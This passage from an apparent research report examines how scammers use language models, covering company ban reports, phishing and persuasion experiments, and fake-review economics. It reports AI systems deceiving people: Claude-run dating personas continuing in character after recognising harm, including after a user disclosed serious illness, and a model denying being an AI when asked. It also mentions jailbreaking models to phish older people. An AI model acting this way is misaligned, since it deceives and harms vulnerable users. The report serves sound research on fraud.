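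By late 2026, changes in the labour market had weakened the insiders' argument about cost. Le (2026), in *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread*, reports that bosses moved out of large Cambodian compounds into hotels, restaurants and apartments in Cambodia and other countries, including Vietnam and Nigeria. People who apply voluntarily appear to fill more of the jobs, and some advertise their experience of managing scam teams. These applicants expect wages, so language models now compete with paid staff in these operations.

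New operations can also be small. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start, because scammers can buy data, scripts and money laundering as services. In October 2026 police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over romance scams run from a hotel rented since June. Police estimate the group took nearly $2 million, or about $22,000 for each person charged. A month of 30 chats with GPT-6 Sol would cost at most $464 at list price. That is a small expense for a group like this, although insiders described the price of language models as an obstacle in 2025.

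Scam operations evidently still need people on camera, despite face-swapping software. Le describes an advertisement from late October 2026 that offered a "model" in Pakistan $4,000 to $5,000 a month for twelve-hour night shifts. Moses Ngeth, a Cambodian security analyst who has reviewed thousands of such advertisements, says they are typically for attractive women to make video calls in romance scams. Even at the list price of the most expensive language model in the earlier estimate, 30 month-long chats would cost about half the advertised salary. A Vietnamese worker who spoke to Gressel and colleagues sat at a laptop while software made small changes to her features so that she could pass as Chinese or Japanese.

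### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI and Anthropic publish case studies of scammers whose accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had reported on by October 2025, including hackers and propagandists as well as fraudsters. In the fraud cases, investigators could see the scammers' drafts and translations. Victims never see this material, and few workers keep it.

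The earliest case here closely resembles what the interviews describe. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mainly to translate private chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. The network also used it to write public comments under social media posts, often about golf, by men who seemed to be over 40 and often worked in medicine. The scammers' profile pictures showed young women, and OpenAI thinks they copied at least some of the pictures from real models or influencers instead of generating them.

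Many of these attempts failed. Some posts got no response, and some targets recognised the scam or told the scammer to leave them alone. These failures are valuable evidence of scammers' ordinary work, because victims who speak to researchers have almost always paid. Other conversations mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not see whether the money moved, but thinks the scammers did defraud some of their targets.

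In June 2025 OpenAI reported a task scam that had texted a job offer to one of its investigators. OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025) describes a network that used ChatGPT mostly to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. The network offered recruits more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charged less than $10 for a thousand. The follow-up messages that every recruit received did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

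That detail makes economic sense, since resending a standard text was already almost free. The same network used ChatGPT heavily once people replied in their own languages and needed individual answers.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes more networks, which probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In one, the scammers had ChatGPT write detailed biographies for invented investment experts and then continue conversations in character. Another invited people to WhatsApp groups where an "expert" and several "investors" discussed their trades. The scammers had written the entire discussion in advance, including the doubts of the less confident investors, and used ChatGPT only to translate it from Chinese in a single block. The messages were fake testimonials for a small audience, and the scammers did not need ChatGPT to stage them.

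Staff at a scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work. They asked for help with schedules, announcements, accounts, and the allocation of desks and dormitory beds, and some asked what penalties online scammers face. These requests provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT made the scams more persuasive, but they strongly suggest that the users worked in a large organisation with live-in staff.

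OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that the company banned after a lead from WhatsApp. The network probably operated around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time and also impersonated police. Some users kept records of employees' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The network used ChatGPT for personas, translations and forged documents, but it still recruited people, possibly by force, to do the chatting. Its advertisements for "chatters" offered flights and meals.

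Recovery scammers use the same tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably also from Cambodia, that posed as at least six law firms and offered to recover money people had lost to other fraudsters. It most often used ChatGPT to translate messages or to make replies sound like an American lawyer's. It also generated a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. Simon received a similar offer after "Emily" took his savings.

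### Chatbots that talk to targets

In the cases above, a person read each reply before sending it, or at least could have. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes a network that removed this step from part of its work. The network, very likely in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia. Paid advertisements led them to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked what sort of woman and relationship they wanted, and sent them to the messaging app Telegram.

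On Telegram, targets received automated messages as well as messages from human operators who used ChatGPT. They then joined a dating platform, where a feed of AI-written announcements congratulated invented customers on their prizes. Next, a human "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate, pushed them to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and had ChatGPT write daily reports that estimated each target's kill value.

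This is a hook stage with a chatbot at the front and people behind it, much like the pilots that insiders described, but in regular use. OpenAI estimates that the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. If the network took $5,000 a day from 300 victims a month, each lost about $500 on average. Losses of that size are typical of a task scam and far below those in romance-baiting.

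The one payment demand that OpenAI reproduces also looks like it came from a task scam. It is for 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, the correct figure is about $1,200.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot, marketed for romance scams, with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Users could ask it for compliments and replies to send to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea, or for help with profile pictures. The user count shows demand for such help, but not how many users were working scammers, how often they used the bot, or whether any targets paid them.

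The most automated case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A studio based in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on the apps, which had talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude ran these conversations, about 2.36 million messages over the two weeks, without a person approving each message.

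That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. An operator who wrote one message a minute for twelve hours would write 720, so the studio would have needed about 230 operators. The Myanmar division that Gressel and colleagues mapped had about 260 people on the hook and line stages, so by this rough comparison the studio had automated about as much chat as a whole division of a compound produces.

The studio's use of Claude probably cost little. Under the assumptions in the previous section, a reply from Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about half a cent, or 0.16 cents with cached text. At those prices, 2.36 million messages would cost between $3,700 and $12,200, or 15 to 49 cents for each person who used the apps. Anthropic does not say which version of Claude the studio used, and the studio bought access through resellers, so its actual bill may have been quite different.

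About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and following users back on social media. These workers reassured users who had begun to doubt, with a weaker AI model from another company suggesting their replies. The ratio counts profiles, not hours worked, but it shows that the studio, like the recruiter who wanted a human model in Pakistan, thought it still needed people who could appear live.

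The dating apps charged for the conversation itself, with users buying coins whenever they ran out of messages, and did not involve investment fraud. The studio could earn money from anyone who kept writing, so unlike a romance-baiting scammer, it didn't need to choose its targets carefully or hand them over to senior staff who would seek a large payment. This may be why chat automation on such a scale appears here first. The case is strong evidence that a language model can keep up thousands of romantic conversations, but no evidence that the same model can persuade somebody to send $50,000 to a fake exchange.

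It also shows how little Anthropic can learn from a single conversation. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, in which the user knows that the character is artificial. No single chat revealed that users believed they were talking to a person or that they were paying by the message. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, in some cases after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but still answered in character. Gressel and colleagues found that commercial safety filters had the same difficulty with romance-baiting chats.

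### Has AI only joined existing workflows?

In October 2025 OpenAI concluded that most of the scammers it had banned were adding AI to existing methods. All the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to do more work with less effort, by translating, writing messages and producing social media content. The interviews support this description, as do the 2026 cases in which staff still hired chatters and kept records of workers' debts.

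The conclusion depends partly on what OpenAI can observe. OpenAI has a record of the messages a worker pastes into ChatGPT, but no AI company would see automation built on a freely downloadable language model that scammers run on their own computers. Scammers also divide work between companies' models, as the dating app studio did, so each company may see one task but not the whole system. OpenAI says that it increasingly finds people using several models.

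Which cases get published also depends partly on chance. An investigator happened to receive the text message about the task scam, WhatsApp provided the lead to the Poipet network, and an independent researcher alerted Anthropic to the romance-scam bot. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are notable and novel examples rather than typical ones. Counting published cases therefore cannot show whether scammers' use of AI is rising, or which kind of use is most common. Both companies also have an interest in how the cases are presented, since each report advertises their ability to catch offenders.

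Even where OpenAI is right about how scammers organise their work, its description does not show how much they gain from language models. The uplift could be large without any new workflow. A translation tool leaves the order of hook, line and sinker unchanged, but it lets an operator who speaks only Chinese talk to people in Japan, Brazil or Italy, whom the operator could previously reach only through a colleague or a poorer translation program. In Herley's model, this increases the number of people the scammer can contact and may lower the cost of each conversation.

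Measuring how much language models help scam operators translate would require comparing them with the translation software operators had before. Google Translate was free long before ChatGPT, though one insider told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT was much better because it could adopt different emotional tones. That improvement over a decent free alternative is plausible, but none of the company reports compares the two.

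OpenAI's February 2026 report offers one piece of evidence that other factors matter more than AI-written text. A propaganda network generated social media posts in the same batch, but some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently because popular accounts had posted some of them. OpenAI also thinks targeted advertising was a main reason people responded to the fake dating agency. The argument is reasonable for getting attention, since the posts had the same origin and only the accounts differed. It does not extend to the months of private conversation that follow, where no popular account can help and the replies are most of what the target sees.

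The dating apps are the clearest exception to OpenAI's description, because AI personas made up three quarters of the profiles. Dating sites have used invented profiles, run by staff or simple software, since well before ChatGPT. The studio replaced most of the labour but otherwise changed the business little. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. For the dating apps it reports scale, but no earnings and no comparison with a studio that pays people to write. AI probably let the studio hold many more conversations, but its effect on earnings is unknown.

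### Does ChatGPT help more people spot scams than run them?

OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and estimates that this is up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, the company found cases in which ChatGPT had correctly identified the scam and given sensible safety advice.

OpenAI does not explain how it counted either kind of use. "Up to" makes three the maximum, so the true ratio could be two or one. Scam use is also much harder to recognise than a question about scams, because a scammer who asks for a translation looks like any other user. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of harmful activity falls into this "gray zone". If it misses many scammers, the real ratio is lower than its estimate.

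Taken literally, the claim also implies that scammers use ChatGPT at least a million times a month. This follows if people use it to identify scams three million times a month, and that is at most three times as often as scammers use it. OpenAI doesn't publish a number for scammers' use, and the estimate depends on both counts using the same unit, such as a message or a conversation.

Even if people used ChatGPT as often to run scams as to check for them, it could prevent more harm than it causes, because a single correct warning can save someone's retirement savings, while a scammer may need thousands of translated messages to get one payment. But many people who ask about a suspicious text would never have paid, and a search engine or a relative might have given them the same answer. Romance-baiting operators also select trusting people, who have little reason to ask ChatGPT about the messages.

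## Experiments on messages and conversations

Experiments can compare how people respond to language models and to human writers. Researchers have people and models write to similar recipients, or let each participant chat with both, and then record who clicks, trusts, complies or pays. Scam workers and AI companies can describe how fraudsters use language models, but they cannot observe how the same target would have responded to an operator without one.

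Language models could raise a fraudster's profit in three ways that need separate tests. A language model that does as well as a human writer saves money, which lowers the cost C in Herley's model. One that does better than a human writer brings in more victims or larger payments from the same contacts. Language models may also let fraudsters reach people they would not otherwise have contacted, because those people looked too poor, spoke a language no operator knew, or were too numerous to write to individually.

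### Personalised emails

The earliest of these experiments tested phishing, in which an email tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or giving away information. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, offered 112 university students a $25 Starbucks gift card and divided them at random into four groups. One group received an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers, and another received an email written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A third received an email the researchers wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a deceptive email look credible and relevant. The last received an email that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers improved using the same rules.

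A year later Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, repeated the comparison with 101 people from universities. This time their software searched the web for information about the recipients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write each one a personalized invitation to a research project. The information was accurate and useful for 88% of the recipients and concerned the wrong person for 4%.

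The table shows how many people in each group clicked the link. The lower figures for 2023 count everyone. The higher ones leave out students who neither clicked nor answered the follow-up questions, and who may never have opened the email.

| Who wrote the email | Clicked in 2023 | Clicked in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 19–28% | 12% (3 of 26) |
| Language model alone | 30–44% | 54% (14 of 26) |
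| Human experts | 69–79% | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Language model with human help | 43–81% | 56% (14 of 25) |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the models improved within a year until they performed as well as human experts. The models probably did improve, but the gap also closed because the experts' emails did worse. Counting all participants, the click rate rose by 24 percentage points for emails written by a model alone and fell by 15 for the experts' emails. The emails offered a gift card one year and a research post the next, so some of the change may come from the offer.

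The groups are also too small to show that the model and the experts were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in 2024 runs from about 28 percentage points in the experts' favour to 27 in the model's. The experiment is much better evidence that both beat the generic email.

In 2024 the experts wrote one email, an invitation to interdisciplinary projects that suited a group of students and researchers, while Claude wrote a different email for each person. Among recipients who explained their reaction, about 40% of those who received Claude's emails said the personal details made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. Yet the click rates were almost the same, so in this group individual research by a model had no measurable advantage over one well-chosen general offer. Heiding and colleagues plausibly expect a shared email to do worse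 in a larger and more varied group, but they did not test this.

People who sign up for marketing emails at a university are not typical victims of investment fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists and recruited 108 older volunteers through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each volunteer received one to three model-written emails. Of the 268 emails, 12 led to a click, each from a different person, so 11% of the volunteers clicked. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently avoided losing money to a real scam only because his bank declined the transaction.

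The test had no emails by human writers, so it cannot measure uplift. It is also a poor guide to which company's model is most dangerous. Meta's model drew 8 clicks from 91 emails sent and ChatGPT drew none from 33, but a true click rate of 9% would still produce no clicks in 33 emails about one time in twenty. The test also used only nine different emails, five of which drew clicks, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. Heiding and Lermen think the real danger is greater than the 11% result suggests, because the volunteers knew they were in a study of emails and received several within a few days.

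By 2026 researchers could personalize phishing emails automatically at very low cost. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected public Instagram posts from 200 accounts and used five language models to write 17,916 phishing emails based on them. About ten posts per person supplied most of the useful information. The researchers put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. The text lengths and prices they give for GPT-4 imply about $0.012, but both figures are far below the cost of half an hour of a person's time.

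The researchers never sent these emails to the account holders, for ethical reasons. They measured success by having other language models judge whether an email was persuasive, personal or credible, and by having 70 survey participants rate screenshots of a sample. On average, the participants found the model-written phishing slightly less suspicious than genuine office emails, rating it 2.75 on a five-point scale of suspicion, compared with about 3 for the office emails and 4.44 for real phishing emails.

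The real phishing emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised most of them as fraud. The most convincing ones are probably missing because nobody reported them, which makes human-written phishing look weaker than it is. The raters also didn't know the account holders. They could judge whether an email sounded personal, but they couldn't notice that it named the wrong friend or city, as the account holder would. The models invented most of the names and places in the emails, and only one or two details per email came from the account holder's posts.

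Personalisation is an old method. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite earlier research in which information from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. Software can now do it without taking a person's time. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per recipient to do the research and writing by hand for four people, while their software did the same work for about four cents.

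### From a click to a payment

Clicking a link commits the recipient to nothing. Somebody may click out of curiosity, or because the offer is harmless if true, and then close the page. A phisher who wants a password may need the person to be careless for only another minute, but an investment fraudster needs them to open an account, believe in an invented balance and transfer savings, usually after weeks of conversation. An email that more than half of its recipients click is a loose filter in Herley's sense, and most of the people who click will never pay.

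Heiding and colleagues tried to bridge this gap in their 2024 paper with an estimate of profit. The expected income from one email is

p · q · m

where p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a payment, and m is the size of that payment. They measured p in their experiment and took m, $136, from industry estimates. For q they found no credible figure for fraud, so they borrowed rates from marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. The lowest industry average was 0.6% and the highest 7.9%. Out of 1,000 recipients, about 540 would click, and between 3 and 43 would pay, depending on which of these rates applies.

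The table applies their middle rate to each kind of email. It values the phisher's time at $5.47 an hour, the average wage in Russia, which the researchers chose because more spam comes from there than from any other country.

| Email | Time per recipient | Expected income | Cost | Profit or loss per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15 minutes | $0.37 | $1.38 | −$1.01 |
| Human experts | 30 minutes | $1.73 | $2.74 | −$1.01 |
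| Language model alone | 1 minute | $1.72 | $0.14 | +$1.58 |

Heiding and colleagues estimate from their own work that the phisher first needs 260 hours to build the software, which costs $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wage. They conclude that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets, whatever the value of q. With their published inputs, the break-even point is nearer 6,200, since the software saves about $2.60 per recipient. The value of q hardly matters because the click rates are nearly equal.

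Whether phishing is profitable depends heavily on the conversion rate. Software can easily beat human experts when they lose a dollar on every recipient, but the phisher must also recover its $16,120 cost. That takes 10,213 targets at the middle rate, 2,859 at the highest and 54,123 at the lowest. Real rates may be even lower. In the Storm spam experiment, only 0.27% of visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy something. At that rate, the phisher would need roughly 300,000 targets to recover the cost.

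The model's advantage over people also depends on how their time is counted. The calculation includes 30 minutes for every recipient of the experts' email, although in the experiment they sent the same email to 24 people. Divided among those 24, the half hour comes to little more than a minute each, and the email costs about 12 cents per recipient, slightly less than the model's. The same objection applies to the generic email, which a phisher writes once and sends to everybody. If it costs only the one cent that Heiding and colleagues allow for sending, it earns about 36 cents per recipient, and the AI system needs some 13,200 targets to earn more. A model therefore has the clearest advantage when there are many targets who are too varied to be sent the same email.

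Other inputs have changed in the fraudsters' favour since 2024. Associated Press reporters found that scam centres already use ChatGPT and Gemini to build their own software. If that cut the development cost by 90%, the break-even points would also fall by 90%.

For investment fraud, the largest omission in Heiding and colleagues' estimate is the time needed to turn a click into money, and they say that their profits are therefore probably too high. In romance-baiting, that time makes up most of the labour. Their estimate supports the narrow claim that models make personal first messages cheap, but the fraud's profitability depends on the conversation that follows, and measuring that requires a different kind of experiment.

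### Seven days on WhatsApp

Gressel and colleagues ran such an experiment in early 2025, alongside their interviews with insiders. They told 32 people, most of them from a university community, that they were studying how people form relationships online. They asked each participant to text with two strangers on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, over seven days. One stranger was a person from the first author's university. The other was software that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write the messages and imitated a person's delays and typing errors. Both followed an agenda based on scam manuals and victims' chats, but offered only friendship. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

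Ten people withdrew, and the other 22 rated both partners on questionnaires about trust and connection. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports average scores of 3.78 out of 5 for the model and 3.31 for the humans (p = 0.007). If participants trusted both equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments.

The gap was clearest in emotional trust, such as whether the participant could confide in the partner (p = 0.004). It was smaller in reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), and in a scale of trust online (p = 0.085), and chance could reasonably explain both of these results. Because the researchers made five comparisons, a stricter threshold of 0.01 is appropriate, and emotional trust and the overall score still meet it. This is decent evidence for a study of 22 people, because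 each participant judged both partners and served as their own control.

The app result is much weaker. The paper reports 46% for the model (10 people) and 18% for the humans (4 people). The 95% confidence interval for each is wide, from 27% to 65% for the model and from 7% to 39% for the humans.

Everyone received both requests, so the test should compare the number of people who installed only the model's app with the number who installed only the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the model's compliance rate "significantly higher", but they give neither a p-value nor the number of people who installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people installed only the model's and none installed only the human's, and the p-value is 0.03. If nobody installed both, the counts are ten and four, and the p-value is 0.18. For any overlap in between,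 the p-value is above 0.05. The experiment therefore suggests that the model was better at getting people to comply, but chance could explain the difference.

The partners also asked for different things. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the model recommended a productivity app that its invented character said they had helped to improve, work the character had been mentioning since the fifth day. Some people who have no interest in a game will try an app a friend has worked on. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but they could have had the model recommend the game to half of the participants and the human recommend it to the other half, so that any difference in the apps' appeal cancelled out.

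It is harder to judge how well the human partners represent real scammers. Greenberg's article describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper the human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and are desperately motivated, and say that their partners probably understate what a syndicate can do. This weakens the claim that a model beats scammers. But real operators handle dozens of chats at once, so they can give each target far less attention than the model can. Participants valued attention. One called the model "a very good listener", and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

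Several conditions made the task easier for both partners than it would be in a real scam:

- **Daily contact was compulsory.** A real target can stop answering after the second message, and most do. The researchers note that participants often chatted for longer than required, but they accept that they could not test whether a model can hold a stranger's interest in the hook stage.
- **The university vouched for the strangers.** Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. Trust in the university may have carried over to them, and people may have installed an app partly because they thought it belonged to the study.
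- **Nearly a third dropped out.** Gressel and colleagues say that the ten who withdrew lacked time or interest and had suffered no harm. Someone who left gave up both partners, so the withdrawals do not obviously favour the model. They do inflate the rates. If all ten would have refused both apps, the figures would be 31% and 13%.
- **No money was at stake.** Deleting an unwanted app takes seconds. The researchers say themselves that the 46% measures a working level of trust and does not predict financial losses.

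They also argue that some conditions made deception harder. Most participants had university degrees and were probably more used to digital tools than typical victims. A week is also short for romance-baiting, although the operator only has to build enough trust to hand the target over to senior staff. Both points are reasonable, but the first assumes that such participants are harder to deceive, and well-educated people also lose money to investment fraud.

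Greenberg reports that only one participant concluded unaided that a partner was a machine. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was software, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, as scam victims often see the warning signs only afterwards. Hindsight can explain why people felt sure, but guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the chats must have contained recognisable signs that people overlooked while they believed both partners were human. Targets who know that a friendly stranger may be a machine might therefore notice more, although some participants who asked their partner directly accepted its denial.

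The software used a Claude model that is no longer available. Anthropic told Greenberg that it has since added systems to detect fraud, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this test probably includes the request to invest, while their software only befriended people. In their newer tests, Claude Opus 5 still never disclosed that it was an AI when users just asked, but it did when users said the deception was unethical. A fraudster could probably repeat the seven-day chat with a current model, perhaps with more interruptions.

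The week-long chat experiment is good evidence that a model can match moderately trained people at friendly conversation and may win more emotional trust. But a scam compound that replaced its workers with a model that only matched them would gain only the difference in cost. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, pointed out to Greenberg that compounds also collect ransoms for trafficked workers, so a compound that replaced them would lose that income.

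### Raising real donations

A much larger experiment did involve money, although only small sums for a real charity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a £1 bonus and, after a text conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 talked to 1,528 people. Eighteen professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, talked to 1,019. Another 341 people chatted about something else, which showed how much participants would give without persuasion.

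Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and Claude raised 21.3 pence more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. Claude's 14.7 pence lead over the canvassers is more reliable, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

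Claude raised the share of participants who donated by only 6 percentage points compared with the canvassers. Most of its advantage came from donors giving more, by about 13 percentage points of the bonus. If fraud worked the same way, a model would raise the yield per victim, Herley's G, more than the number of people who pay. But persuading somebody to give 70 pence instead of 40 from a bonus they have just received is weak evidence that a model could persuade a victim to send $50,000 of savings instead of $5,000. The charity was also real, so a participant who looked it up would have found reassurance instead of warnings.

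The reasons for Claude's success may matter more to fraudsters than the donation figures. In three other experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had people and models argue for political positions and measured how far participants changed their minds on a 100-point scale. Models beat ordinary participants, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

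A model used in romance-baiting has to limit the length and speed of its replies, because answering a question about its day with 300 flawless words in under a second would expose the persona as fake. The software in the seven-day experiment kept its messages short and waited before sending them. A fake investment adviser, a customer support desk or an advertised "AI trading assistant" faces no such restriction, so these parts of a fraud may gain more from a model's ability to produce many arguments quickly.

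The limited model still performed as well as the best human group, the debating champions, who had moved opinions by 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants. Scam operators, who train for a few weeks, are probably closer to the ordinary participants than to the champions. That would fit the result of the seven-day chat, in which short messages from a model won more trust than those from university staff. The comparison is indirect, because it compares political opinions with friendship, and the researchers did not test how a speed limit affects donations.

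Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. This suggests that false claims could help fraudsters in a conversation of ten or fifteen minutes, but a victim of investment fraud has months to check a claim or mention it to a relative.

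When the researchers contacted the donors again about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of Claude or the canvassers on a new donation. The effect on political attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effects of a short conversation therefore wear off, which limits a fraudster who talks to somebody once, but not one who writes every day and receives the money before the target's trust fades. No published experiment combines weeks of contact with requests for the participants' own money, and one with realistic stakes would be hard to justify because it would have to cause the harm it measures.

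### People whom nobody would have contacted

These experiments are least informative about reach. The participants had all signed up, so the researchers did not have to find them or get past a platform's defences. In the conversation experiments, participants had also agreed to talk. Evidence about reach therefore comes mainly from costs.

The profit estimate by Heiding and colleagues shows how language models could increase the number of people who receive personalized phishing emails. At the middle rate, a recipient is worth about $1.73 to the phisher. An individual email costs $2.74 if a human expert writes it, which would lose money, and 14 cents if a model does. If a recipient's expected value lies between those two costs, a personalized email is profitable only if a model writes it. Many of these people already receive generic spam, but the new emails would mention personal details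 such as their research or their dog.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues show that this can extend beyond prominent people. They drew their 200 accounts at random from 10,000 public ones, and half had fewer than 20 posts from the year studied. A person with few posts is therefore exposed too if their account is public.

A phishing email has to reach its recipient to work. In 2024 Heiding and colleagues had to rewrite their generic phishing email several times because email programs kept blocking it, and they sent all their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that delivery has become the main obstacle now that the writing is almost free. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, in persuasion generally, the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its power to persuade. They doubt that a capable model can always reach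 its targets, because platforms check accounts and may check them more strictly as AI improves.

Language models may extend fraud operators' reach most through translation, which is among the uses that insiders and OpenAI report most often. These experiments do not test it. The phishing emails were in English, Gressel and colleagues required participants to write in English, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments about British policy. An experiment could give some operators a language model and others an ordinary translation program, then count how many strangers keep answering each group.

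## Fake reviews and testimonials

A fake testimonial has to look as if a real customer or investor wrote it. This takes convincing text, which a language model can supply, and an account that seems to belong to such a person. Amazon sellers were buying the two together long before ChatGPT, and the prices they paid show which was scarce.

### What a fake review cost before language models

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to write five-star reviews. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each had around 16,000 members and received about 568 requests for reviews a day, though the same people often belonged to several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, and new ones soon replaced them.

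A seller would post a picture of a product. A group member bought it on Amazon at full price and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. Sellers paid reviewers extra for only about 15% of products, $6.24 on average. They wanted reviewers in the United States whose accounts already had a history of reviews. Because the reviewer had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase".

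The refund cancels out the customer's payment, so the seller loses only the product and the charges on the sale. If the seller pays nothing extra, one review costs

M + P · (τ + F + c)

where M is the cost of making the product, P its price, τ the sales tax rate (6.56% on average), F PayPal's fee (2.9%) and c Amazon's commission (usually 8% or 15%). The table applies this to a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make.

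| What the seller pays for | Cost per review |
|---|---|
| Making the product | $15.00 |
| Amazon's commission, at 8% | $2.00 |
| Sales tax | $1.64 |
| PayPal's fee | $0.73 |
| Writing the review | usually nothing extra |
| Total | $19.37 |

All the money in the table goes towards a real purchase by a believable customer, who writes the review at no extra charge. At the list prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 could write a 70-word review for less than a cent, but the seller would still have to pay $19.37 for the purchase. At most, a model could make the reviewer's job easier, so that people accept slightly worse terms. Cheap text therefore gives almost no uplift where a fake review needs proof of purchase.

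He and colleagues also worked out how many extra sales a review must bring in to pay for itself. If λ is the share of the price left after making the product, the number is

(1 − λ + τ + F + c) / (λ − c)

The seller of a $25 product needs 2.4 extra sales to break even if the product costs $15 to make, and 8.1 if it costs $20. Fake reviews therefore suit cheaply made goods best, which are the goods customers are likely to complain about.

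The researchers followed roughly 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers. After recruitment began, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 stars to about 4.5, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from around 16 units a week to 20, including the reviewers' own purchases. The gain in ratings faded within two to four weeks. Once recruitment stopped, sales fell, one-star reviews became more common, and ratings ended up lower than before the campaign. Two months after the campaign ended, more than a fifth of new ratings were one star among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when it started.

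Many sellers also cut prices and bought advertisements, which may explain some of the extra sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers of 74 products started recruiting reviewers around that time and gained almost no reviews. Compared with these, the other products had a sales rank about 31% lower, and a lower rank means more sales. (The paper reports 45.5%, but its coefficient of −0.375 on a logarithmic scale gives 31%.) The comparison group is small, and its products were older and had more reviews, which the researchers corrected for by matching similar products. The result is still good evidence that buying reviews raises sales of ordinary goods for a few weeks.

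Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on these products, but the median delay was 53 days, by which time most campaigns were over. The deleted reviews had more of the features that reassure shoppers. They were about a fifth longer than the remaining reviews, had nearly twice as many photographs, and were slightly more likely to be verified purchases (98% versus 96%).

### Judging reviews by their wording

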